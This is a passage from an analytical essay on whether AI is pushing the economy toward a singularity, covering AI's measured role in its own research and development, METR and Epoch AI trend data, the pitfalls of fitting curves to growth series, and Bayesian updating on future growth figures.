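Most of these causes would move only one or two indicators. Weaker unions would raise the capital share but not TFP growth, and government borrowing would raise interest rates but not the share of software. Unrelated causes would be unlikely to raise all 12 indicators at once and keep them high.

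The most serious rival explanation is that companies are building data centres and buying software because they expect AI to be profitable. This spending would raise information capital's share, electricity generation and possibly interest rates, even if AI never makes the economy more productive. The July readings are close to this pattern. The three indicators that measure growth in output or productivity are all neutral, while four of the six raised readings concern information capital or electricity.

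Heavy spending on data centres could be either a boom or the early stages of an approach to a singularity, because firms would have to build the machines before the machines could raise output. If the spending is only a boom, productivity growth will stay where it is and investors will eventually stop paying for more data centres. A singularity would require productivity growth to rise, and capital's share of income should then rise along the supply chains that make the machines.

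## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

If AI has begun to speed up its own development, the companies that build it should notice long before national statisticians do. The feedback loop only needs AI that is good at improving AI. That work happens on computers, and researchers can often tell within hours whether a change made a program faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the "narrow" abilities that improve AI from the "broad" ones that raise output in the rest of the economy. Narrow abilities could improve faster and faster while broad ones did not, for instance because there is too little data to teach AI messier work.

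AI research is also too small a part of the economy to noticeably change GDP growth by itself. If an industry that makes up 0.1% of GDP doubled its output in a year, it would add only 0.1 percentage points to growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, 90% of whom said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. That result doesn't rule out large productivity gains inside a few AI companies.

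However, most figures about what happens inside those companies come from the companies themselves, which sell the products they are measuring.

### How much of the research does AI do?

Anthropic rates its research tasks on a scale that Epoch AI developed, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By its own count, its AI model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, as Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or did large parts under close direction. It was not fully autonomous in any area. The company based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

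The share of research tasks that AI leads doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude leads a quarter of the tasks but everyone still waits three weeks for the same experiment to finish, research goes no faster.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much work AI agents do in the company's research organisation. Before June, the agents worked fewer hours in total than people did. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Researchers were also running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but they had more computing power too.

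OpenAI also used an AI system to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, for both easy and hard tasks. But someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents did very little high-level planning. In line with the weak-link argument, OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

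### More code, slightly more software

The best evidence on how much extra activity turns into results comes from outside the AI laboratories. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They used Microsoft's records to find out when each developer started using AI tools, and compared each one with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: one that completes lines of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

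| Stage of production | Level after adopting AI tools, as a multiple of the level without them |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by 30%. People still have to review the code and decide what to release, and AI has sped up those steps much less. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of only 0.25 between AI output and the human effort that follows it. At that elasticity, if the two matter equally at one stage of production, an unlimited supply of AI-written code would raise that stage's output by only 26%.

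Users have benefited even less. New apps have become more common on three of the four marketplaces the study examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen on any of them. Either the additional apps are poor or people take a long time to find them.

These results may not carry over to an AI laboratory. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for internal use, and a laboratory needs better models rather than more apps. But The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a similar bottleneck at Anthropic, where human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more code. The company calls this an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing for calculating how much a whole process speeds up when one part does. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, the researcher does only about 1.8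 times as much work.

Anthropic reports that its contributors merged roughly eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents must therefore have more than doubled a researcher's output, if a line of code is as useful as it used to be. Some of his colleagues disagree. In an online discussion of his argument, one reader pointed out that if research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding used to take half the time, then even instant coding could only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise would mean that the proportions aren't fixed or that much of the extra code is wasted. Another reader described the second possibility, in which faster coding lets people test more product ideas but good ones turn up about as often as before.

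### Has progress itself become faster?

In August 2026, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR's investigation at the company, published in November, found that the scores of Anthropic's models on a collection of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's overall range, which allows for other sources of uncertainty, is 1.3 to 3.

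The two statements are compatible, because METR does not attribute the whole acceleration to AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI contributed about 80% of it, with a lot of uncertainty. If that is right, progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI, and was 1.9 times as fast with it. AI therefore makes research about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not cause the acceleration.

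Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump, when Claude Mythos appeared, and otherwise a steady pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models, which METR could see, are included. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times shortly before, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models.

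Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the company's redactions to the report by arguing that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. METR's team disagreed about some points, according to Scripps News's *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

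METR cautions that the benchmarks may exaggerate the improvement because their tasks are easy to check, and that the doubling is relative to progress between 2023 and 2025, which may have been unusually slow. A company can also speed up by catching up with its rivals. Still, this is the only estimate from researchers who could examine a laboratory's unpublished data at length, and it is better evidence of faster progress than the amount of code or the number of agents.

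Employees' own estimates are much higher and much less reliable. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR regards these answers as very weak evidence, because staff gave them little thought and one person's speed is not the same as the company's. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. In a survey summarised on METR's *Featured Research* page, 349 technical workers typically said AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and METR doubts even these lower figures. In a randomised trial in 2025, experienced developers were 19% less productive when using AI tools.

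When AI works alone on a research problem, its contribution still looks small. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Each model started from a recent record and had a budget of up to $10,000. According to The Decoder, 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast, and each 1% gain had taken people roughly 16 hours of work, mostly on ideas that failed.

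*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI research agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low-hanging ones. On this view, a new AI model speeds up progress until it has made the improvements within its reach, and progress then slows until a better model arrives. Progress can also slow because AI improves only part of the process. If two training steps each use half of the computing power, and AI makes one of them a thousand times more efficient, the total computing power needed falls by only about half.

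### Two trend lines

Public trend data cover more companies and a longer period. According to METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, its time horizon at a 50% success rate doubled roughly every 200 days between 2019 and 2025, but has doubled every 89 days since 2024. If doubling times kept shrinking, growth would be super-exponential.

The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen steadily, by about 14 points a year, since September 2024. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI also found that the index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. So both measures show an acceleration around 2024. A single acceleration could be a shift from slower to faster exponential growth, and it doesn't show that the pace will keep rising.

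As with chess ratings, whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch AI's data that tripling training compute adds about seven points to the index, regardless of the starting amount. A gain of fourteen points a year is therefore equivalent to almost a ninefold annual increase in computing power. Recent progress is linear in index points but exponential in the computing power needed to match it. METR's task lengths, with their shorter doubling time, look super-exponential. None of these units is a natural measure of intelligence or economic value.

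Even measurements of task length depend on the success rate required. When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5, the model's time horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 50% result was a record, but the 80% result was about the same as for older models.

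METR is also running out of difficult tasks. Its January update raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. A few months later, Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes as the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. Beyond that point, a slightly better model and a much better one could get similar scores, so the data stop being useful where super-exponential growth would be easiest to recognise.

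Both trends also mix better software with more spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At seven points per tripling, that growth alone would add 9 to 10.5 points a year to Epoch AI's index, or about two-thirds to three-quarters of the recent rise. The calculation is rough because companies have published little about training compute since 2024. But if it is approximately right, most of the trend reflects spending on computers. A self-sustaining loop would have to keep accelerating without that growth in compute.

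### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to answer this by multiplying the links in the loop. They ask whether progress would accelerate if a company had no additional staff or computing power. The loop has three links:

1. More efficient software makes AI more capable. A 10% gain in efficiency adds about 0.6 points to Epoch AI's index.
2. More capable AI adds to research effort. Nobody has measured by how much.
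3. More research effort makes software more efficient. The strength of this link is the ratio λ/β, and the paper sets it at 1, because software efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year.

With these values, progress sustains its own acceleration if each point on the index raises research effort by more than 15%. To estimate the actual figure, the paper uses a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity in February 2025, when the best Claude model scored 16 points lower than Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, a 10% improvement in software leads to a further one of about 5.5%, then 3%, and the effect fades.

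Fourfold is probably too high, which strengthens the conclusion that the loop was not sustaining itself, but the value of λ/β could weaken that conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast software efficiency grows each year: 2.5-fold for the largest models (Hans Gundlach and colleagues), threefold (Anson Ho and colleagues), 3.5-fold (Parker Whitfill and colleagues), and tenfold (Ho, in a later article). The first two cover only pretraining, the main stage of training, and the others cover the whole process. The table shows what each estimate would imply if research effort tripled every year and the first link stayed the same.

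| Annual growth in software efficiency | Implied λ/β | Gain in research effort per index point needed to sustain acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (Whitfill and colleagues) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (Ho) | 2.1 | 7% |

If the tenfold estimate is right, 9% is already enough. Of the earlier estimates of λ/β, only the central one for language models is also high enough for that. Research effort may also have started growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI says the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding rose a hundredfold in six months. If companies are putting in far more effort to get the same progress, the true ratio is lower. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose tracking the capital share of AI research spending,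 which would help show how quickly computers are replacing staff as the main input.

The second link is probably getting stronger. In October, Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made them 12 times as productive. Even if they were right, the average gain since February 2025 would be at most about 15% per point, because their best internal model presumably scores more than 16 points above the Claude available in that month. But their estimate doubled between Mythos 5 and that internal model. If both estimates are right, the doubling would exceed the threshold if the two models were less than about four and a half points apart. Public sources don't report the gap, and the polls are too weak for a firm conclusion either way.

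In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their caution seems right. The best available calculation suggests that the loop was recently too weak to sustain itself, but the inputs are so uncertain that it might be close to the threshold now.

The calculation also leaves out how long each round takes, which determines how fast even a strong loop can run. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September and a third in September or October. These dates don't show how long a round takes, because a company can train several models at once. If it started a new model every month and each took six months to develop, it would finish one every month, but an improvement in one model could still take six months to produce a better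 successor. The dates are also too few and too imprecise to show whether the intervals are getting shorter.

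## How soon could evidence tell an asymptote from gradual change?

Growth that is heading for an asymptote looks ordinary while the asymptote is still far away. As derived earlier, the growth rate after t years is

g(t) = g₀/(1 − t/t*)

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start and t* is the number of years from the start to the asymptote. The table applies this to a world economy that grows by 3% a year at the start.

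| Years to the asymptote | Feedback exponent | Growth after 5 years | Growth after 10 years | Years until the acceleration is clear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 4.3 | 6% | infinite | 6 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 4% | 6% | 10 |
| 33 | 2 | 3.5% | 4.3% | 14 |
| 67 | 1.5 | 3.2% | 3.5% | 27 |
| 333 | 1.1 | 3.0% | 3.1% | 122 |

The last column depends on how much growth varies from year to year for other reasons. World growth has ranged from −2.8% to 6.6% since 1961, according to Trading Economics. American growth stayed between 1.8% and 3.0% from 2015 to 2019, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Gross Domestic Product* series. In the next five years it ranged from −2.2% to 6.4%, with a standard deviation of about 3 points, on a closely related measure, the bureau's *Real average of GDP and GDI*.

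The table assumes that annual world growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. Averaging over five years reduces this to about 0.67 points if the years are independent. If the underlying growth rate stayed at 3%, a five-year average would exceed 4.1% only one time in twenty, so 4.1% can serve as the alarm level. The last column gives the year by which an accelerating economy would have an 80% chance of setting off the alarm.

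Lower or higher variation would change these times only moderately. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the signal would become clear after 8 years for an asymptote 20 years away and after 21 years for one 67 years away. With a standard deviation of 2 points, it would take 11 and 31 years.

A near date for the asymptote is much easier to refute than a distant one. If the asymptote were 20 years away, growth should average 4.9% between the fifth and tenth years, and the chance of seeing 3% or less would be under 1%. If it were 67 years away, growth should average 3.4% in those years, and 3% would not be surprising.

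An asymptote within 20 years would also require very strong feedback, with an exponent of at least 2.7. Kremer's simple model has an exponent of 2, and Roodman estimated 1.55. Anyone who expects a singularity within two decades must therefore think that the economy will soon depart from its current growth curve.

A high five-year average isn't enough on its own to show an asymptote either. American growth averaged 5.8% between 1962 and 1966, then fell to 2.5% in 1967, according to World Bank figures reproduced in Statistics Times (2026). Even steady growth, checked every five years, would set off a false alarm about once a century.

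A few decades of rising growth also cannot prove that an asymptote lies ahead. An economy whose growth rate starts at 3% and doubles every ten years never reaches infinite output. Its growth rate would be 4.2% after five years and 6% after ten, almost the same as on a path to an asymptote in year 20, and no realistic statistics could tell the two paths apart in that time. By year 15, its growth rate would be 8.5%, compared with 12% on the path to the asymptote.

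### What the 1990s showed

American productivity in the 1990s is a real-world test of how quickly economists notice a change. Output per hour grew by 1.5% a year between 1973 and 1996, by 2.9% over the next ten years and by 1.6% over the 15 years to 2022, according to the Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025). The computer and internet boom was a one-time boost that raised growth for about eight years and then faded.

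At the time, many economists thought the gains were only a business-cycle upswing, according to the New York Fed. The economists James Kahn and Robert Rich built a model in which trend growth switches between a low rate and a high one, which the Cleveland Fed puts at 1.3% and 3.0%. Using only the data available at each date, the model detects the shifts of 1997 and 2005 within about two years. Kahn and Rich found that productivity data alone were not enough, so the model also uses data on wages and consumption.

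Two years is fast, but the model is this fast partly because it assumes only two possible growth rates. Estimating the trend takes longer if it can take any value. Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025), in *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth*, let the trend drift freely and found that estimates made at the time lag behind those made with hindsight. The US Congressional Budget Office first put trend TFP growth at 1.2% for both 2008 and 2010. In 2021 it revised the 2008 figure to below zero and the 2010 figure to about 3%. Corrections to old data cause some revisions to the trend, but Goto and colleagues found that most come from observing later growth.

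Recent productivity figures are just as uncertain. Erik Brynjolfsson, director of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, estimates that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average rate over the past decade (Fortune, 2026). He thinks AI investment is beginning to pay off but wants to see several more periods of sustained growth before calling it a trend.

The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) used a similar two-speed model to estimate the chance that the United States was in a high-growth period at the end of 2025. The estimate was 57% based on output per hour, but only 21% based on TFP. With data ending in 1997, the model gave a similarly unclear result, although the boom had already begun. The paper takes this as grounds for cautious optimism. That seems fair, but the Cleveland Fed notes that its own model has given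 several false alarms, mostly around major turning points such as the 2007–2009 recession.

Neither model includes a state in which growth keeps rising, so even a reading of 100% would only mean that productivity was growing as fast as in the late 1990s, not that it was approaching an asymptote. To distinguish a boost from an acceleration, economists would have to wait to see whether growth rose again. On the path to an asymptote 20 years away, growth is 6% in year 10, and it would take another four or five years to rule out that it had levelled off there. On the 67-year path, it would take about 12 years after year 27.

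### Why different curves fit the same data

The start of a curve gives little information about how it ends. The next table shows three quantities that start at 1 and initially grow at a continuously compounded rate of 20% a year. One grows exponentially, one grows hyperbolically with an asymptote in year 20, and one follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 20.

| Year | S-curve | Exponential | Hyperbola |
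| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.4 | 16 |
| 15 | 11 | 20 | 256 |

After two years, the three curves differ by less than 3%. If the measurements were wrong by 10% either way, nobody could tell which curve they came from.

Even perfect data might not help. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes a quantity that grows exactly exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling, and only then slows down. Before the halfway point, infinitely many perfect measurements could not determine the ceiling. Early data determine the initial growth rate well, but only data from around the bend or later determine the ceiling.

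S-curves fitted too early tend to put the turning point close to the present. When Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and refitted the curve as cases came in, the estimated turning point moved along with the date of the forecast until the real turning point arrived. A July 2020 paper made the same mistake with COVID-19, predicting a peak that October and 14 million infections in total. The actual number was more than ten times as high.

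The same problem affects forecasts of AI. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models and found that progress had passed its fastest point on 6 June 2025. METR had found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. The S-curve had a smaller average error than METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't like for like. They minimised errors in the task lengths themselves, whereas METR minimised errors in their logarithms. A 10% error on a 200-minute task is 20 minutes, so it counts for far more than a 100% error on a five-minute task in the S-curve fit, but for much less in METR's.

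They argued that the data can't rule out a plateau and gave a reason to expect one, but they didn't intend a firm forecast. In their theory, each new technique follows its own S-curve, and the techniques multiply one another's effects. Progress looks exponential as long as a new technique takes off before the last one levels off, as happened when developers began training language models to reason step by step. The exponential growth would end if the breakthroughs stopped.

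Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* reports that the next model released landed above the fitted curve. This counts against the fit more than against the theory, which allows for further breakthroughs. New data are a much fairer test of a curve than the data used to fit it.

Astral Codex Ten proposes that anyone who doesn't understand what drives a trend should by default expect it to last about as long again as it already has. On one version of this rule, a trend that is a years old has a chance of t/(a + t) of ending within the next t years. The result depends on the starting date chosen. If the present AI trend began in 2019, it has a 22% chance of ending within two years. If it began with the acceleration of 2024, about two and a half years ago, the chance is 44%. The trend of about 3% world growth since 1900 has a 14% chance of ending within 20 years, and it could end in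 stagnation as easily as in an explosion.

### Why a hyperbola nearly always gives a date

Fitting the simplest hyperbola to a rising series gives an asymptote date even if the series has no asymptote. This happens because the reciprocal of a rising quantity falls, and a straight line through falling points eventually reaches zero. Suppose an economy always grows by 3% a year. A hyperbola with an exponent of 2 that matches its present size and growth rate has its asymptote 33 years from now. Repeating the calculation ten years later would again put the asymptote 33 years away.

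One useful check is to refit the curve every few years and see whether the predicted date moves. With the exponent fixed at 2, the date stays the same if growth is hyperbolic, moves one year later each year if growth is exponential, and moves two years later each year if the quantity rises by a fixed annual amount. Roodman's preferred date receded almost as fast as time passed, which is close to what exponential growth would produce. The population date moved by only about four years between the 1960 paper and Yakovenko's fit, but population had stopped following the curve by then. A stable date therefore shows that a hyperbola has described past growth well, but doesn't show that it will continue to do so.

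Different ways of fitting also give different dates. *The World Population Singularity*, a blog post, reports that 300,000/(2100 − x) fits twelve thousand years of population estimates well, but notes that no theory predicts such a formula. If the result is in millions of people, the formula gives 3 billion for the year 2000, half the true figure, so a curve that fits twelve millennia well can still be badly wrong about the decades that matter most for the date.

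Pedersen (2026), in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, turned the problem into a joke with a serious lesson. He fitted hyperbolas to five measures of AI progress and announced a date in 2034, with a countdown in milliseconds. The formula was

y = k/(t* − t) + c

Each series had its own k and c, but all five shared the same t*. The added constant c makes a hyperbola with a very distant asymptote practically a straight line. When Pedersen fitted all five series together, a straight line fit best, so the best-fitting t* was always the latest date in his program's search range.

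He then looked for series that fitted some finite date better than any later one.

| Series | Does it bend towards an asymptote? |
| --- | --- |
| Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test | No, and a test score can't exceed 100% |
| Amount of AI text per dollar (logarithm) | No |
| Time between major model releases | No |
| Share of code written by the AI tool Copilot | Impossible to tell, because it has only two data points |
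| Research papers about "emergent" AI behaviour | Yes |

Pedersen's date depended entirely on the number of papers, so it did not change when he corrected three wrong MMLU scores that a reader had found. He concluded that people's excitement was growing hyperbolically while the machines improved at a constant rate.

The conclusion about machines is weaker than it sounds. He took the logarithm of text per dollar, so a straight line there means exponential improvement. Picking one series out of five is also risky. If each series independently had a 20% chance of bending by accident, the chance that at least one did would be 67%.

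Longer series allow a better test. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* fits six measures of computing with curves that can grow faster or slower than an exponential, and allows for errors that persist from one year to the next. Doubling times shrink in all six. This is reasonable evidence of super-exponential progress in computing, but as Nordhaus found, economic growth did not accelerate along with it.

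### A switch that gives no early sign in GDP

The calculations so far assume that the economy is already on a smooth curve. Growth might instead stay normal until AI can do most research, and then take off. This possibility has a basis in the weak-link models described earlier, which allow for steady growth until machines take over the last few tasks.

If this view is right, another decade of 3% growth would reveal little, because growth before the switch would look the same as under gradual change. After the switch, the evidence could arrive very quickly. Suppose machines that can build more machines account for 0.1% of the economy's output, and their output triples every year while the rest grows by 3%.

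| Year after the switch | Growth of the whole economy | Machine sector's share of output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 2.4% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 16% | 17% |
| 6 | 37% | 38% |

Growth is unremarkable for three years. In the fourth year it is higher than in any year since 1961, and two years later it is well above Nordhaus's 20% threshold. Governments would have about two years between the first record figure and an economic singularity, minus the time statisticians take to publish the data. Yet the example has no asymptote, because each sector grows at a constant rate, as in Hanson's model.

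To test this view earlier, researchers have to look at its condition instead of GDP. Useful evidence would include AI systems completing whole research projects without help, or software efficiency doubling faster each time at a laboratory that had stopped adding staff and computers. If AI did nearly all the research at several companies for years and progress did not speed up, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis, even if GDP growth had been normal throughout.

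### What five more ordinary years would mean

Bayes' rule shows how much a period of normal growth should change the probability of each hypothesis. It multiplies each hypothesis's initial probability by the chance that hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. In this illustration, the evidence is five more years in which world growth averages less than the alarm level of 4.1%. The initial probabilities are assumptions. The last column assumes that a second such five-year period follows, and that each hypothesis gives it the same chance as the first.

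| Hypothesis | Initial probability | Chance of five ordinary years | Product | After five years | After ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradual change | 50% | 0.95 | 0.475 | 66% | 74% |
| Smooth near-term acceleration | 20% | 0.2 | 0.04 | 6% | 1% |
| Later switch | 30% | 0.7 | 0.21 | 29% | 24% |

The five-year column adds to 101% because of rounding. Near-term acceleration almost disappears, while the later switch hardly changes in the first five years. The total probability of some kind of take-off falls from 50% to 34%, and then to 26%.

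The result depends on how many years away the "near-term" asymptote is. With the variation in growth assumed earlier, a 0.2 chance of staying below the alarm level fits an asymptote about eight years away. If the asymptote were 20 years away, growth over the first five years would average only 3.5%, and that chance would be 0.83. The probabilities after five years would then be 56%, 20% and 25%, so the probability of the smooth acceleration would have barely fallen.

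The 0.7 for the later switch also commits its supporters to roughly a one-in-four chance that the switch happens and shows up in GDP within five years. If they said instead that ordinary growth was just as likely on their view as on gradual change, their figure would be 0.95, and five uneventful years would raise the probability of a later switch from 30% to 36%. That rise would come from the failure of the near-term hypothesis, even though supporters of the later switch had predicted nothing different from gradual change over those years.

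### When is it fair to postpone the date?

Moving a predicted date later can be the correct response to evidence. Suppose a forecaster thinks that, if a switch is coming, it is equally likely in each of the 20 years from 2027 to 2046. The median date is the end of 2036. If no switch has happened by the end of 2031, only the years 2032 to 2046 remain, and the median moves to the middle of 2039. This shift is consistent with the original forecast, which gave those later years a 75% chance.

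But besides moving the date, the forecaster should also become less confident that a switch is coming at all. If the initial probability of a switch was 30%, and the only alternative hypothesis guaranteed ordinary growth, five years without a switch should reduce that probability to about 24%.

An honest forecast date can move back by a full year every year. If the chance of a switch is the same each year, the expected wait never gets shorter, just as someone who keeps failing to roll a six can still expect to need six more throws. But after a hundred throws without a six, it would be reasonable to start suspecting that the die has none, and a long enough run of years without a switch would likewise raise doubts about whether one is possible.

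Forecasts of peak oil show how long such postponements can continue. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Later forecasters repeatedly predicted an imminent peak while production kept rising, as Sandberg and colleagues recount. They were right that oil is finite, but that was not enough to predict when production would peak.

The claim becomes untestable if its supporters redefine the condition after each failure. "Growth will take off when AI can do most research" is testable if they say in advance which research they mean, how they will measure AI's share of it, and how many years the economy may take to respond. If they instead conclude from the lack of a takeoff that AI wasn't yet good enough, no growth figures could count against the claim. Changes in both directions, like those the AI Futures Project made, are a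 good sign.

Sceptics can make their view just as untestable. Someone who predicts every year that AI is about to level off will eventually be right, and Astral Codex Ten describes how official forecasters repeatedly expected the growth of solar power to flatten while it continued at the same rate. A sceptic who attributed every rise in productivity to the business cycle would have missed the boom of the 1990s. Believers in gradual change should therefore also say in advance what would change their minds, for example two consecutive five-year periods in which world growth averaged more than 4.1% and was higher in the second.

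### Observations that would separate the possibilities

The times in the table use the assumptions above. For AI software, they assume that efficiency still triples each year at the start. The last row uses the range of delays from the earlier illustrative calculation.

| What to observe | Growth heading for an asymptote | One-time boost | Gradual change | Time to become clear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
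| World growth, averaged over five years | Keeps rising from one period to the next | Rises, then levels off or falls back | Usually stays between 2% and 4% | 10 years if the asymptote is 20 years away and 27 if it is 67 years away, plus 5 to 12 years to rule out a boost |
| Asymptote date, refitted with the same exponent | Stays put | Moves closer, then recedes | Recedes by a year or more every year | Two to three decades for world output, less for smoother series |
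| Trend growth in American output per hour | Passes 3% and keeps rising | Stays near 3% for some years, then falls back | Stays between about 1% and 3% | About two years to notice a jump and up to a decade to see whether it lasts |
| Doubling time of AI software efficiency, allowing for extra staff and computers | Shrinks with every doubling | Shrinks once | Stays the same or lengthens | About two years for three doublings |
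| Capital's share along the electronics supply chain | Approaches 100% | Rises, then stops well short of 100% | Stays roughly flat | Several years, since a chip shortage can raise profits temporarily |
| World growth after AI does nearly all AI research | Exceeds its post-1961 record and keeps rising | Rises by a few points, then stops | Barely changes | 2 to 25 years after AI reaches that point |
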